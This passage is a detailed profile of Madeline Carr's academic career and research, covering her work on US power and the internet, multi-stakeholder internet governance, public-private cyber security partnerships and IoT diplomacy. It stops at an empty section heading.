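# Madeline Carr: from international relations scholar to UCL professor of cybersecurity

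## Education and academic posts

Madeline Carr is Professor of Global Politics and Cybersecurity at University College London (UCL). She studies how emerging technology affects national and global security, and how governments, companies and international bodies respond. She trained in international relations (IR), the study of politics between states and of the other actors that shape it. She became an academic after a first career in film, television and the web, and worked at two Welsh universities before joining UCL.

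| Date | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | University of Tasmania | First degree |
| 2011 | Australian National University (ANU) | PhD in International Relations |
| Up to about 2012 | ANU; Newcastle University (Australia); Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University (Japan) | Teaching |
| 2012 to 2016 | Aberystwyth University | Senior Lecturer in International Politics and the Cyber Dimension (title in use by 2016) |
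| 2016 to September 2017 | Cardiff University | Senior Lecturer in International Relations |
| From October 2017 | UCL, Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy (STEaPP) | Associate Professor of International Relations and Cyber Security |
| From about 2019 | UCL, STEaPP | Professor of Global Politics and Cybersecurity |
| At some point after December 2019 | UCL, Department of Computer Science | Same chair |

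Most of the evidence for this chronology comes from short biographical notes that host organisations published alongside an article, a fellowship or a committee list. Many are undated, and some were already out of date when they appeared. For example, REPHRAIN's *Madeline Carr* (2023), the profile page of a UK research centre on privacy and online harms, is dated June 2023 and still lists her as director of RISCS, the UK's Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security. RUSI's *Professor Madeline Carr*, a note from the London defence think tank, gives her term in that post as 2018 to 2022. The Org, an aggregator of staff profiles, gives years for nearly every job, but it dates one lectureship "2012-2006", so any year that rests on it alone is approximate. Firmer dates come from a library catalogue, a public grant record and a set of conference slides.

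### Media work and a doctorate

The fullest account of her early career is *Madeline Carr*, an entry published by Welsh Crucible, a development programme for researchers in Wales. She took part in 2014, and the organisers later added an update to the entry. According to the entry, she worked for many years in film and television production and in web hosting and design before turning to academic work. The Org also lists her as a director of a company named Fearless Media from about 2002 to 2006. If those years are right, she was still a director when she took her first degree at the University of Tasmania in 2005. That degree has the weakest evidence of any item in the table, since the biographical notes begin her education with the doctorate.

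The ANU library holds Carr's doctoral thesis, *The irony of the information age* (2011), a study of US power and the internet, and its catalogue lists Katherine Morton, Mark Matthews and Lorraine Elliott as supervisors. According to *Madeline Carr*, an author note on the American news site Truthout, she has taught at ANU, at Newcastle University in Australia and at Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University in Japan. Welsh Crucible describes the Japanese post as short and places it between her doctorate and her move to Wales. She may have kept a connection with the university after that job, because The Org also lists her as a visiting professor there.

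### Aberystwyth: a master's degree about the internet

Aberystwyth University hired Carr to start a master's degree in the international politics of the internet, though it had planned a degree of this kind before she arrived. The university's *Masters in Connectivity* (2011) announced a one-year course that would begin in September 2012. The vice-chancellor, April McMahon, launched it at a reception in London on 22 November 2011. Eight departments were to contribute, from Art to Computer Science, led by International Politics. The announcement does not name Carr. Truthout says she arrived in 2012 to develop the new master's, while Welsh Crucible says she came to "initiate" it.

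The degree changed its name early on. A module description from Aberystwyth University refers to a new degree in "The Politics of the Internet", formerly "Connectivity", for teaching in 2013–14. Carr calls it the master's in the International Politics of the Internet in her notes. Most likely, she took over a very broad plan and the degree narrowed towards politics once a specialist was in post, although no document records who chose the new name. It is also unclear whether any students began in September 2012, as the university had planned.

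The original prospectus, a November 2011 Aberystwyth University flyer called *Connectivity*, suggests why the department needed a specialist. The degree's 180 credits were split equally among a core module that staff from all eight departments would teach, options from at least two faculties, and a dissertation. Computer scientists offered "The Internet and How it Really Works" and a course in forensic computing and ethical hacking, and lawyers offered one on computer systems and the law. International Politics, the lead department, was responsible for cyber security and cyber warfare, yet its three options were general courses on critical security studies, strategic problems and international history, and none had the internet in its title.

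The politics department wanted the Connectivity degree partly out of institutional ambition. Aberystwyth University's *MA Study in the Department of International Politics* advertises the department as the first Department of International Politics in the world, and the university promoted Connectivity as the first master's of its kind anywhere. McMahon wanted a high-profile centre that would also attract business and the public. Employment was another consideration, and module descriptions pointed students towards jobs in telecommunications policy, cyber security, internet governance and foreign policy.

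The intellectual case was that international relations (IR) had not kept up with its subject. Aberystwyth University's *International Relations and the Internet*, the description of a master's module for 2015–16, begins by noting that much of the world had come to depend on an open and unsecured computer network for payments, diplomacy, weapons systems and critical infrastructure (systems such as energy, finance and transport whose failure would harm a whole country). It then lists questions that the discipline had not answered: how the internet relates to older components of state power such as the economy and the military, what it does to legitimacy and authority, why states treat the same technology differently, and whether it affects all of them in the same way.

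The description does not name the module's convenor, but Carr's influence on it is clear. It repeats the opening sentence of her thesis abstract word for word and covers the same three cases: cyber security, internet governance and network neutrality (whether network operators must treat all traffic alike). An earlier version, which Aberystwyth University wrote for the Connectivity degree, has ten two-hour seminars and requires no advanced technical knowledge. Students spend the first weeks on the philosophy of technology before turning to the cases.

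One of those early seminars deals with the social construction of technology, an approach that recurs throughout Carr's work. It explains a technology's form and effects by the choices and interests of the groups around it, whereas the more familiar view treats technology as an outside force that has an impact on society. Researchers who use the approach identify the groups with a stake in a new technology, ask what each wanted from it, and trace how one version prevailed over others that were also technically possible. People tend to forget that there was a choice once a design has settled. *The International Politics of Cyberspace*, a later chapter on the subject, cites Carr's 2016 book for the point that technology reflects the priorities, values and social relations of its makers. When she took up a fellowship in Sydney in 2023, UTS's announcement, *Professor Global Politics & Cybersecurity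 at University College London to join HTI* (2023), named social construction of technology as her approach to comparing how countries govern AI.

Multi-stakeholder internet governance, another of Carr's long-standing subjects, suits this kind of analysis. The term means that governments, companies, engineers and civil society run the internet's shared systems together. The usual example is the system of internet addresses, which every connected device relies on and somebody has to coordinate worldwide. Students on the Aberystwyth module learned that a private, non-profit organisation based in California did this job, rather than any body of states. The engineering doesn't require this arrangement, and governments that had little part in making it can reasonably ask who represents them. The module presented those questions of representation as far from resolved.

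The department also taught the subject to undergraduates, in a module on internet freedom as both a human right and an aim of foreign policy. In describing the module, Aberystwyth University said that its new master's was leading an emerging field. This is a department praising its own degree, but it shows that soon after Carr arrived the department was presenting the politics of the internet as one of its specialities. Her job title, Senior Lecturer in International Politics and the Cyber Dimension, reflected this. The title appears in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Madeline Carr* (2016) and in the publisher's author note for her book.

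### Cardiff

Carr spent between one and two years at Cardiff, though short accounts of her career usually leave this out. The best evidence for the post is UKRI's public grant record for *International Cooperation on Cyber Security for Critical Information Infrastructure Protection*. It lists her as principal investigator in the Cardiff School of Law and Politics on an award that ran from 29 February 2016 to 30 September 2017.

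Her arrival date at Cardiff is less certain. The Australian Institute of International Affairs still listed her at Aberystwyth on 13 May 2016, more than two months after the Cardiff award started. The institute may have printed an old note, or the award may have begun before she changed universities. Either way, she moved in 2016. Sources also differ on her rank. Welsh Crucible lists her as Senior Lecturer in International Relations, while The Org also lists the higher grade of Reader. The annual report of RISCS (2017) calls her "Prof. Madeline Carr at Cardiff University", which must be a mistake, because her next post was an associate professorship.

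At Cardiff she seems to have started developing a degree for the second time. The grant record describes new postgraduate teaching on the security of the Internet of Things (everyday and industrial devices connected to the internet) within a master's in international relations. It also mentions an MSc in Global Politics and Digital Technologies, then awaiting approval, with a planned start in September 2017, when she was about to leave Cardiff.

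### UCL: from STEaPP to Computer Science

The grant record shows when Carr left Cardiff, because research awards in Britain can follow the researcher. Her Cardiff award closed on 30 September 2017, and a second one, worth £98,484 and marked as a transfer, opened the next day. The record does not name the receiving university, but other evidence points to UCL. According to Welsh Crucible's update, she moved there from Cardiff as Associate Professor of International Relations and Cyber Security. Coventry University's *Evaluating Cyber Security Evidence for Policy Advice* describes a joint project with UCL that also started on 1 October 2017. RISCS had listed the same project under Carr's name at Cardiff earlier that year.

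Her new department, STEaPP, belonged to UCL's Faculty of Engineering Sciences. By the department's own account, UCL opened it in 2013 to bring academics, policymakers and engineers together on public problems. According to a pre-launch preview in the trade magazine The Engineer, the reasoning was that practising engineers increasingly had to make or advise on decisions with large public consequences, and that technical training does not settle the conflicting values involved in deciding what ought to happen. In its submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, UCL similarly argued that engineering's effects on society called for sustained contact with policymakers. UCL Engineering also argued that public policy needs several kinds of expertise and evidence.

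This reasoning fits cyber security well and explains why an engineering faculty would want an IR scholar. An engineer can design a more secure device, but whether manufacturers adopt the design depends on regulation, cost and what other countries require of the same product, which are matters of politics and negotiation. The grant Carr brought with her dealt with international cooperation to protect critical infrastructure. The department also valued joint work with officials. REF 2021's *Impact case study database* includes a map of UK cyber security policy that Carr and her colleague Alex Chung produced with a government department and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on the subject.

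This approach is called sociotechnical cyber security, the study of security as a product of people, organisations and politics as well as machines. For example, a software update that closes a security hole protects nobody until an organisation installs it. While a purely technical study would examine only whether the update works, a sociotechnical one would also examine who in the organisation decides on updates, what they know about the risk and what a shutdown would cost them. RISCS, which Carr directed from 2018, takes its name from this field.

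She became a professor within about two years of the move, in 2019 according to The Org. Conference slides by Carr, Shaikh and colleagues (2019), *Policy challenges in UK cybersecurity*, show that she had the title by December of that year and list her department as STEaPP. They are the last dated evidence of her in that department.

She therefore moved to Computer Science after December 2019, but the exact year is not on record. The World Economic Forum's *Madeline Carr* lists her as Professor of Global Politics and Cybersecurity in UCL's Department of Computer Science. The page's 2026 copyright line is weak evidence of the text's age, because the text still describes as "new" a national research centre on the Internet of Things in which she had a leading role. RUSI gives the same chair without a department, and adds that she co-directs a centre for doctoral training in cyber security at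 UCL. Her professorship is not in doubt, and Computer Science is the best available answer for her department in late 2026, though the source is the World Economic Forum rather than UCL.

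## Theory and policy history: US power and the internet

### A source of power and of weakness

Carr built her doctoral thesis around a remark by Barack Obama. In 2009 he called it the "great irony of our Information Age" that the states which had made the most of the internet were also the most exposed to attack through it. Carr calls this a power paradox. A government must weigh economic growth and wider public diplomacy against stolen intellectual property and attacks on critical infrastructure, all of which come from the same network. She argues that no previous technology had seemed both a strength and a weakness in quite this way, although railways and power grids also gave an enemy something to attack.

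Carr later discussed the example of Estonia in *Crossed Wires* (2016), a short article on international cooperation. In April 2007, during a dispute with Russia, more than a million computers flooded the websites of Estonia's president, parliament, banks and news services with requests. After three weeks the country cut itself off from foreign internet traffic to get its systems working again. Estonians already did much of their business with companies and government only online, so the attack hurt them far more than it would have hurt a country with few internet users.

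IR's established approach to technology did not help with this problem. In *US Power and the Internet in International Relations* (2016), the book that grew out of her thesis, Carr explains that for most of the 20th century scholars counted technology as a material ingredient of state power. They assumed that better factories would make any state richer and better weapons would make it stronger. When the internet arrived, some scholars treated it like earlier technologies and reused Cold War concepts such as deterrence and arms control. Others expected it to transform politics by weakening sovereignty and strengthening citizens and non-state groups. In a similar dispute after the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East, the writer Clay Shirky stressed the liberating uses of social media, while Evgeny Morozov stressed surveillance and repression.

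Carr objects that both camps assume the technology itself has an effect, and that this effect is the same everywhere. She calls this the "universal effects" approach. Governments and protesters can use the same surveillance tools against each other, so a scholar can list many examples for either side but has no way to decide which list counts for more. Neither camp could explain Obama's irony. If technology simply adds to power, the leading state should be the safest. But the United States also gained a great deal from the internet, which is hard to explain if the internet simply takes power away from states.

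### The method

Carr therefore asked instead what American politicians believed about power when they made decisions about the internet, and how those beliefs shaped the technology. She drew on IR for ideas about power, both material (the economy and the armed forces) and social (legitimacy, authority and values). She did not commit to one theory, because she wanted to record whatever ideas the politicians expressed. She drew on the philosophy of technology for terms to describe beliefs that politicians seldom state openly, such as whether a technology develops on its own or people direct it.

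She also borrowed two concepts from the social construction of technology. A "reverse salient" is whatever people see as the problem holding a technology back. Her example, from the scholar Wiebe Bijker, is the 19th-century bicycle chain. Nobody thought an exposed chain was a fault while the riders were men in trousers, but it became a problem when women began to ride in long skirts, and bicycles were then fitted with chain guards. The guard is therefore evidence of a change in society rather than in engineering. A "relevant social group" is the set of people whose needs a decision favours, so when someone calls a design the best, the researcher has to ask who it is best for.

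Carr first went through 25 years of congressional hearings, policy documents, speeches and debates, and noted which internet issues politicians kept treating as problems. She set aside those with no clear bearing on state power, such as medical records and internet use in primary schools, which left cyber security, internet governance and network neutrality. Supporters of network neutrality wanted rules to stop the companies that carry internet traffic from blocking or slowing a rival's service. The Cato Institute's *Economics Network Neutrality* replied that there was little sign of such abuses after more than a decade of broadband. For each of the three issues, Carr examined how politicians described the problem, which kind of power they had in mind and whose needs they put first, and then compared the debate with the policy that followed.

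Hearings were a major source for *US Power and the Internet in International Relations* (2016). UCL, which later submitted the book to REF 2021, counted more than 150 hearings over 15 years. Committee members open with statements but then question witnesses without a script, and Carr found that these exchanges revealed politicians' priorities in a way that formal speeches often did not. She also read bills, including failed ones, and interviewed a few senior policymakers from the late 1980s and early 1990s, a period with fewer accessible documents.

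### A worked case: internet governance

This case concerned the management of the Domain Name System, the database that matches website names to the numbers computers use to find each other. Jon Postel, an academic, had run it while the internet was small. By the late 1990s there were far too many requests for new names and numbers for him to handle, and the US government had to decide who should take over.

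*Power Plays in Global Internet Governance* (Carr, 2015), an article in *Millennium*, quotes Al Gore's 1989 speech to Congress on a bill to support high-performance computing. Gore contrasted natural resources, which a nation either has or lacks, with information technology, which any nation with enough talent and determination can create. This idea about power shaped internet policy when Gore became Bill Clinton's vice-president. They treated the internet as a way to expand markets and so strengthen the United States after the Cold War. The government had owned most of the early network and banned commercial traffic on it, which gave companies a reason to build their own lines at their own risk. The administration then opened the network to business in the mid-1990s.

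The US government took the same approach to the internet's address system. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that took over the system in 1998, worked under a zero-dollar contract with the US Department of Commerce. American politicians treated business as the relevant social group. In *Making Sense of Communication Power and the New Information Warfare*, a review of Carr's book, Maréchal (2017) writes that, as a result, they assumed from the start that internet governance should protect intellectual property, and hardly anyone challenged them. She adds that the internet might have a very different structure if they had put another group first.

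Such records are good evidence of how politicians argued for a decision but weaker evidence of why they made it, since a member of Congress who wants to help an industry has every reason to talk about national strength in public. The records also cannot show how much the decision changed American power. Measuring that would require some measure of power and a plausible account of what would have happened if, say, a United Nations agency had run the address system. Carr argues only that the choice was political and that the people who made it expected it to benefit the United States.

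### Three findings

The thesis's best supported finding is that political decisions, such as those about ICANN, directly shaped the internet and still affect who can control information. Carr also found that politicians held several ideas of power at once, and that these favoured conflicting policies. A measure that protects networks can damage privacy or free expression, which the United States also promotes abroad. When such aims clashed, she treated the politicians' choice between them as a clue to how they expected power to work. Her conclusion about cyber security was unexpected. According to Maréchal, she found that politicians tried to maximise the security of the state through social rather than material power.

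Carr also found that in many debates politicians did not seem to think the decision was theirs to make. This was clearest in the debate over network neutrality, where both sides appealed to something outside politics, either the free market or the internet's supposed natural character, and both claimed to defend freedom. Carr concluded that ideas about power shape a technology only when politicians also believe that people can shape it. Three cases are limited support for such a broad claim, especially as the belief was absent in only one of them. The governance case also complicates the claim, because Clinton and Gore too thought that the private sector should lead. On Carr's account, the difference is that they used the government to give it that role.

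### From thesis to book

The book came out in February 2016 and seems to be a shorter version of the thesis rather than a new study. The thesis has 405 leaves and the British Library lists the book at 221 pages, though typescript takes up more room than print. The book swaps the thesis's title and subtitle but keeps its framework and three cases, and the introduction still refers to "this thesis" in several places. In Aberystwyth University's record, the book's abstract repeats much of the thesis abstract but leaves out the detailed findings. The book also has a chapter on the internet's political history, which Carr had already covered in a chapter published elsewhere, *The Political History of the Internet* (2012).

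Reviewers liked the book. Maréchal, of the University of Southern California, wanted every graduate course on IR theory to assign the chapter on technology theory. She also concluded from the book that campaigners for network neutrality might do better to present it as essential to American power than as a guarantee of freedom. Ana Stuparu, a doctoral candidate at ANU, praised the research and the writing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Reading Room*, but thought that more economic analysis or a comparison with other countries might have strengthened the argument. This criticism is fair, because Carr offers her method as a model for research on other states but takes all three of her cases from the United States, which did most to build the internet.

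### Daniel McCarthy's account

Daniel McCarthy worked on the same subject at the same time as Carr. Aberystwyth awarded him a doctorate for *Power, Information Technology, and International Relations Theory* in 2011, the year Carr completed her thesis at ANU, and Palgrave published his book in 2015, a year before hers. Both reject the idea that technology comes from outside politics, but they differ over what happens once people have made their choices.

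McCarthy, who draws on Marxist historical materialism and the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, argues that a technology remains biased after it is built. In his view, the internet is a product of American liberal capitalism and favours the free flow of information. A government that dislikes this must change its practices or pay for filtering, so the design gives the United States an advantage. McCarthy calls this institutional power because it works at a distance in space and time. He connects it to the "Open Door" tradition in US foreign policy of trying to open foreign markets to capital and foreign political systems to liberal democracy.

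Carr, by contrast, writes that the internet has no values or purpose of its own and that these come from the people who use it. Taken literally, this contradicts McCarthy, but in the same introduction she writes that the early developers' values are fundamental to the network's design and that its use constantly reinforces them, which is close to his position. The two accounts differ more in what they can explain. McCarthy's steady Open Door policy helps to explain the pressure on foreign governments, but accounts less well for the quarrels in Washington that Carr studied. Her approach explains these quarrels but gives little direct evidence of their effects abroad.

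Carr reviewed McCarthy's book for the Australian Institute of International Affairs in *The Power and Politics of US Foreign Policy and the Internet*. She called the book a major contribution and concentrated on its account of US policy, without pursuing the disagreement. She highlighted his point that filtering also reduces a government's legitimacy, now that internet freedom is part of a human rights agenda. She also welcomed his criticism of the belief that internet start-ups succeed on merit alone, since companies such as Google and Facebook had needed substantial capital.

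### Whose power the multi-stakeholder model serves

In her article *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance*, Carr turned from decisions in Washington to the international system that grew out of them. She argues that multi-stakeholder internet governance mostly reinforces the power of those who set it up, namely the US government and others whose interests match its own. Aberystwyth's records list 108 citations for the article and 61 for the book.

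Carr sets out the case made by the model's defenders before she criticises it. They argue that because the internet affects commerce, defence, culture and private life, the people involved should have a more direct say than their governments can give them. They also say that engineers and companies know the technology better than diplomats do and can adapt more quickly. Bertrand de la Chapelle, a writer on internet governance, adds that each side learns from the others, because governments have to deal with technical expertise and companies with questions of public policy. The scholar Laura DeNardis credits the decentralised system with much of the internet's resilience and stability.

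Defenders of the system can accept that it is political. In a 2014 talk on *The Global War for Internet Governance*, DeNardis said that political and economic power struggles were being fought through conflicts over governance. Defenders can also point to the alternative. *The Rising Geopolitics* (2016) describes China and other governments that want more control over information as favouring a multilateral system, run by states from the top down in the name of social order and national sovereignty.

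Carr's criticism relies on Antonio Gramsci's idea of hegemony, in which a dominant group rules less by force than by persuading others that its programme serves everyone. Once people associate the multi-stakeholder model with freedom and democracy, opposing it looks like opposing freedom. She then looks at governments, companies and civil society in turn.

Washington loses little when governments are kept out, because American preferences are already part of the system, but governments that disagree lose their main way to object. The policy is therefore less neutral than it sounds. At a United Nations telecommunications conference in December 2012, the United States campaigned against what it called a UN takeover of the internet. Eighty-nine countries still voted for the proposed changes, while 55 sided with Washington, and the result was an impasse.

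Carr thinks that the largest companies add to American power, although companies are supposed to balance governments. When an international business group proposed five representatives for a coordinating committee, all five were Americans, from firms including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Civil society has the least influence, and its presence makes the process look consultative. Of 60 organisations at a planning meeting for NetMundial, a 2014 conference in Brazil, more than two-thirds came from the West or Brazil. Civil society groups made network neutrality a priority at the conference but felt they had made no headway.

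These membership figures are Carr's most concrete evidence, but they show who took part, not who got their way. Her claim about companies also depends on whether they want the same things as the US government. She supports it with the history of the Clinton years and the state's help in enforcing digital copyright, but accepts that companies and the government have had disputes. The article also doesn't establish that a system run by states would spread power more widely, since it might move power to governments that censor.

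Carr does not recommend such a system. She calls the working internet a triumph of collaboration, and asks for a broader range of companies, a more representative civil society and frank recognition that governments will pursue their national interests. She worries that governments that feel excluded will treat the internet as sovereign territory, as China and Iran had begun to do.

### Internet freedom and international cooperation

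Carr had already made a similar argument about a single American policy in *Internet Freedom, Human Rights and Power* (2013). The paper examines "21st Century Statecraft", the State Department's name for adding digital networks and tools to traditional diplomacy. Carr accepts that the policy had a real human rights aim, but argues that the department had also found a way to use individuals' online activity to promote state power. The department called this "civilian power". It was less reliable than conventional instruments, but few people questioned its legitimacy.

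Later writers have linked principle and interest more openly. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a critic of the policy traced its opposition to censorship to the promotion of electronic commerce. *The US Just Logged Off From Internet Freedom*, published by Tech Policy Press, argued that an open internet had served both American interests and human rights, and criticised Washington for abandoning the cause. Carr thought in 2013 that people overlooked the element of power in the policy, but that element has since become an argument for keeping it.

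*Crossed Wires* uses the paradox from the thesis to help explain why states cooperate so little on cyber security. The countries that depend most on the internet have the most to protect, so others have less reason to join in. Trust is also difficult because attackers can hide their identity or make an attack appear to come from another state. NATO, the Western military alliance, faced this problem after the attack on Estonia, when its treaty's promise of collective defence did not clearly cover cyber attacks.

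The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, faced a different problem. It asks states to align their criminal laws, including on subjects where they disagree, such as copyright and, through a later addition, racist material. By the time Carr wrote, 47 states had ratified it, only eight of them from outside the Council of Europe, which drew it up. She also notes that many newly independent states want a larger role in writing the rules they are expected to follow. Carr presents these obstacles as subjects for further research rather than as tested explanations. Her grant on international cooperation to protect critical infrastructure, which began the same year, covered many of the same issues.

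## Research with officials, companies and boards

### A partnership without shared aims

Carr's thesis dealt with the decision to leave the internet largely to business, and she next studied one consequence of that decision. Where critical infrastructure was privately owned, governments needed the owners to protect it from cyber attack, and they called this arrangement a public–private partnership. By about 2000, companies owned some 85% of critical infrastructure in the United States. American presidents from Clinton onwards described the partnership as the "cornerstone" of national cyber security, but none had defined it. Carr (2016), in *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies*, asked what governments and companies expected of each other.

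She examined the strategies of 17 states, including Estonia, India, Japan and South Africa, but analysed only the American and British ones closely. The United States had based its cyber security strategy on the partnership since 2000, and British policy followed the American model. Comparing two similar countries allowed her to look for small differences, whereas a comparison between the United States and China would have raised too many other possible explanations. The study therefore cannot show whether a state that still owns its power stations has the same difficulties, so Carr proposed China as the next case.

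Over 18 months she also held informal interviews in both countries with officials responsible for cyber security, staff of infrastructure companies and private security firms. The company staff were reluctant to be identified, so she kept the interviews anonymous and used them to support her findings rather than as the basis for them. *The Problem of the P3* (Carr and Crick, 2015), an earlier version of the paper presented at a conference in February 2015, already contained the main argument, although a round of interviews was still to be completed. The argument therefore rests mainly on strategies, congressional testimony and American audit reports, which readers can check.

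Interviews are still useful in a secretive field, because people will mention things in private that are not in any official strategy. Company staff consistently told Carr that they shared information most readily with people they knew well, which is a weakness in a sector where staff change jobs often. Several interviewees made the same points separately, sometimes from both sides of the partnership. But Carr does not say how many people she interviewed, and those who agreed to talk may have had different experiences from those who refused. Such interviews can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is.

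### What each side expected

The British strategy referred to a "common challenge" that government, companies and individuals would meet together. George W. Bush's 2003 strategy was blunter, declaring that the federal government could not and should not secure the networks of private banks and energy companies. An FBI official had told Congress in 2000 that the government had neither the responsibility nor the expertise to do so. Governments expected companies to look after their own networks, follow best practice and share information about threats. If companies did this well enough, governments could avoid regulating them.

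Companies accepted part of this. According to Carr, they would pay for security as long as preventing a failure cost less than dealing with one. Suppose a day's blackout would cost an electricity company £5 million. The company has no commercial reason to spend £50 million preventing it, even if hospitals and other businesses would lose far more than that. Companies also feared being sued if they accepted liability for the security of their systems. They were willing to deal with individual hackers, but argued that organised criminals, terrorists and hostile states were the government's job.

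That division of labour depends on who the attacker is, so it is hard to apply during an attack, when the company often doesn't know who is responsible. When hackers broke into Sony Pictures in 2014, many security specialists suspected an insider, while the US government blamed North Korea.

Companies and officials both wanted to share information, but each had reasons to hold it back. A company cannot always tell a technical fault from a low-level attack or the start of a large one. It may also want to fix a weakness before its competitors hear of it, and security firms make money by selling information about threats. Officials cannot pass secret material to people without security clearance. Even a company employee with clearance may be unable to act on a warning, because acting would reveal what the government knows. Officials also check warnings so thoroughly that some arrive too late.

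Carr's most systematic evidence comes from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2010 it examined five infrastructure sectors and found that four were largely carrying out the plans and best practices that the government expected of them. The fifth, information technology, met only one of ten government expectations to a great or moderate degree. Carr found this especially worrying because the other four depend on information technology.

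These results are more favourable to the partnership than her overall verdict that it was "dysfunctional", since most sectors were doing much of what the government had asked. In her view, a central problem was that the government also expected companies to spend more on security than their own costs and benefits justified. She cites a second audit, from 2013, in which many of the experts consulted thought that companies had not done enough to protect critical infrastructure. Companies replied that the government had not made a convincing business case for spending much more.

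Carr concludes that partnerships succeed when the partners share interests or, if they don't, when rules govern them, and that this one had too little of either. She does not argue that regulation is necessarily the answer. She suggests calling the arrangement a "relationship", considering a strategy for national cyber resilience instead of national cyber security, and studying states that kept their infrastructure in public ownership. Her argument about incentives is persuasive, but her evidence that governments refused to take charge is mostly American, and the clearest statements of that refusal date from 2000 to 2003.

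### Better networks, clearer contracts or more law

Myriam Dunn Cavelty and Manuel Suter had proposed a different remedy in 2009. They also thought that governments and companies needed to rethink how they cooperated, but they wanted infrastructure protection to rely as far as possible on networks of companies that organised and regulated themselves. As Carr describes the proposal, the government would coordinate and motivate these networks instead of supervising them closely. This partly answers her point about incentives, since a large enough subsidy could make extra security worthwhile for a company. She objects mainly on grounds of accountability, because voters can remove a government that fails to protect the water supply but not a network of water companies.

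Jamie Collier, then a consultant at the security company FireEye, shares Carr's impatience with vague talk of partnership. In *Optimising Cyber Security Public–Private Partnerships*, a personal commentary for RUSI, he argues that the term covers many arrangements and that governments should choose between them according to the task. Under Britain's Industry 100 scheme, for example, company staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on new problems. This builds trust, but companies can spare only limited resources for unpaid work. A paid contract gives the government more expertise but builds less of a community. Collier also says the two sides need each other's information because intelligence agencies can spy on attackers, while security companies can see inside their customers' networks.

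His advice would make individual schemes work better, but it does not settle the question at the centre of Carr's argument, which is who should pay when the public needs more protection than a company would buy for itself. His employer also sold the kind of service he recommends governments consider buying.

British governments have since done more of what Carr said was missing. Regulations introduced in 2018 require operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and to report serious disruption. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend regulation to large and medium-sized data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT systems, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, updated in June 2026. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers. The government's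 example is a company that provides pathology services to the National Health Service. A cyber attack on the company in June 2024 led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death.

Several of the Bill's measures address problems Carr described. Companies would have to notify their regulator of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, even if the attack had not yet disrupted a service. The NCSC would receive the same information. The duty to manage risk already covers equipment failure and human error as well as hacking, so a company cannot leave out a threat because it considers hostile states someone else's responsibility. Ministers could also order companies to act against an imminent threat to national security, which is very different from the American approach of 2003.

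The disagreement over cost would continue. Companies would still own the systems and pay to protect them, but they would argue with a regulator over what is proportionate, under the threat of higher fines. The government estimates that the legislation would cost less than £150 million a year and that cyber attacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion, but the second figure covers the whole economy and the Bill would apply to only part of it.

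The Bill was still not law in early December 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would consider the Bill again on 7 December. Its critics in Parliament mostly want more regulation. Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026) reported that a Lords committee had called the Bill's scope limited and that peers had defeated the government twice in October, once to demand regular reviews of the law. Carr's account of two partners avoiding responsibility therefore describes the Britain of 2016 better than that of 2026. Her claim that the market alone would not provide enough security has lasted better, since the case for the Bill depends on it. The Bill's title also pairs security with resilience,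 the word she preferred, though nothing suggests that ministers took it from her.

### PETRAS: engineers and diplomats

At UCL Carr worked mostly in teams. The largest programme was PETRAS, a £24 million UK university research hub on the cyber security of the Internet of Things (IoT), where she worked on standards, governance and policy. Her colleagues led some of the best-known work. REF 2021 credits Irina Brass with bringing together officials, standards-makers, small companies, retailers and consumer groups, and the findings went into a free guide to IoT standards for small firms. Carr had a separate £280,000 project on international cooperation to protect infrastructure in the IoT.

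Carr herself was interested in how diplomats understood the technology. With Feja Lesniewska, she attended international meetings on cyber security between 2016 and 2019, interviewed participants informally and studied the positions of eight international organisations. They also reviewed 58 research projects from 26 countries and ran five workshops for policy and technical specialists, four of them at the United Nations' annual Internet Governance Forum. They used the method of Carr's thesis, asking what each group saw as the problem and whose version of it prevailed.

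Most international discussion of the IoT was about making money from it or preventing surveillance through it. Carr and Lesniewska thought this left out what was new, the ability of connected devices to act on the physical world. A steering failure in one car causes a road accident, but the same failure in every London black cab at once would be a matter of national security. Many cheap sensors also can't support passwords or software updates, so their owners cannot secure them later.

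Diplomats had barely begun to discuss this. The main UN expert group on cyber norms, the shared expectations about how states should behave in cyberspace, had received only three written submissions that mentioned the IoT, and one of them described it as a low priority. An expert from a technologically advanced country thought the IoT's effect on legal control over data was interesting but too complex for the group to take up. Even at the Internet Governance Forum, engineers and policy specialists could spend a week at the same venue and hardly meet.

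Carr and Lesniewska looked to climate policy for a better model. Climate negotiators can use reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gathers published research in a form that governments can use. This gives negotiators a common scientific language, which cyber security lacks. Carr and Lesniewska also admired the 2015 Paris Agreement for including cities and industries that set their own targets, and they suggested a UN technology adviser as a possible first step.

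The history of climate policy is mixed evidence for this proposal. The panel's findings had informed the debate since the late 1980s, yet UN negotiations struggled for two decades before Paris, so shared science was not enough to produce an agreement. Carr and Lesniewska accept that shared science does not end policy disputes. The proposal is harder to apply to cyber security because a government that hopes to use a software flaw against a rival has good reason to keep it out of any shared report.

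Some technical experts already cooperate across borders without waiting for diplomats. Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) handle attacks and help organisations recover from them. For *CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity*, Tanczer, Brass and Carr (2018) interviewed representatives of these teams and concluded that the teams form an "epistemic community", a group of experts with common knowledge and standards. The teams solve everyday problems together and can sometimes work around political tensions that stop officials from doing so. The paper calls this science diplomacy. Carr is the last of its three authors, and Leonie Tanczer is the first.

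People who work in CSIRTs can explain how they cooperate, which few outsiders could do. They are less able to judge whether their cooperation makes governments more willing to agree, because that would also require evidence from diplomats. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that national teams differ in structure, mandate and technical sophistication, although international networks often recognise them despite these differences. A team with a narrow mandate or close ties to a security ministry may have less freedom to help a rival state.

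### How officials judge evidence

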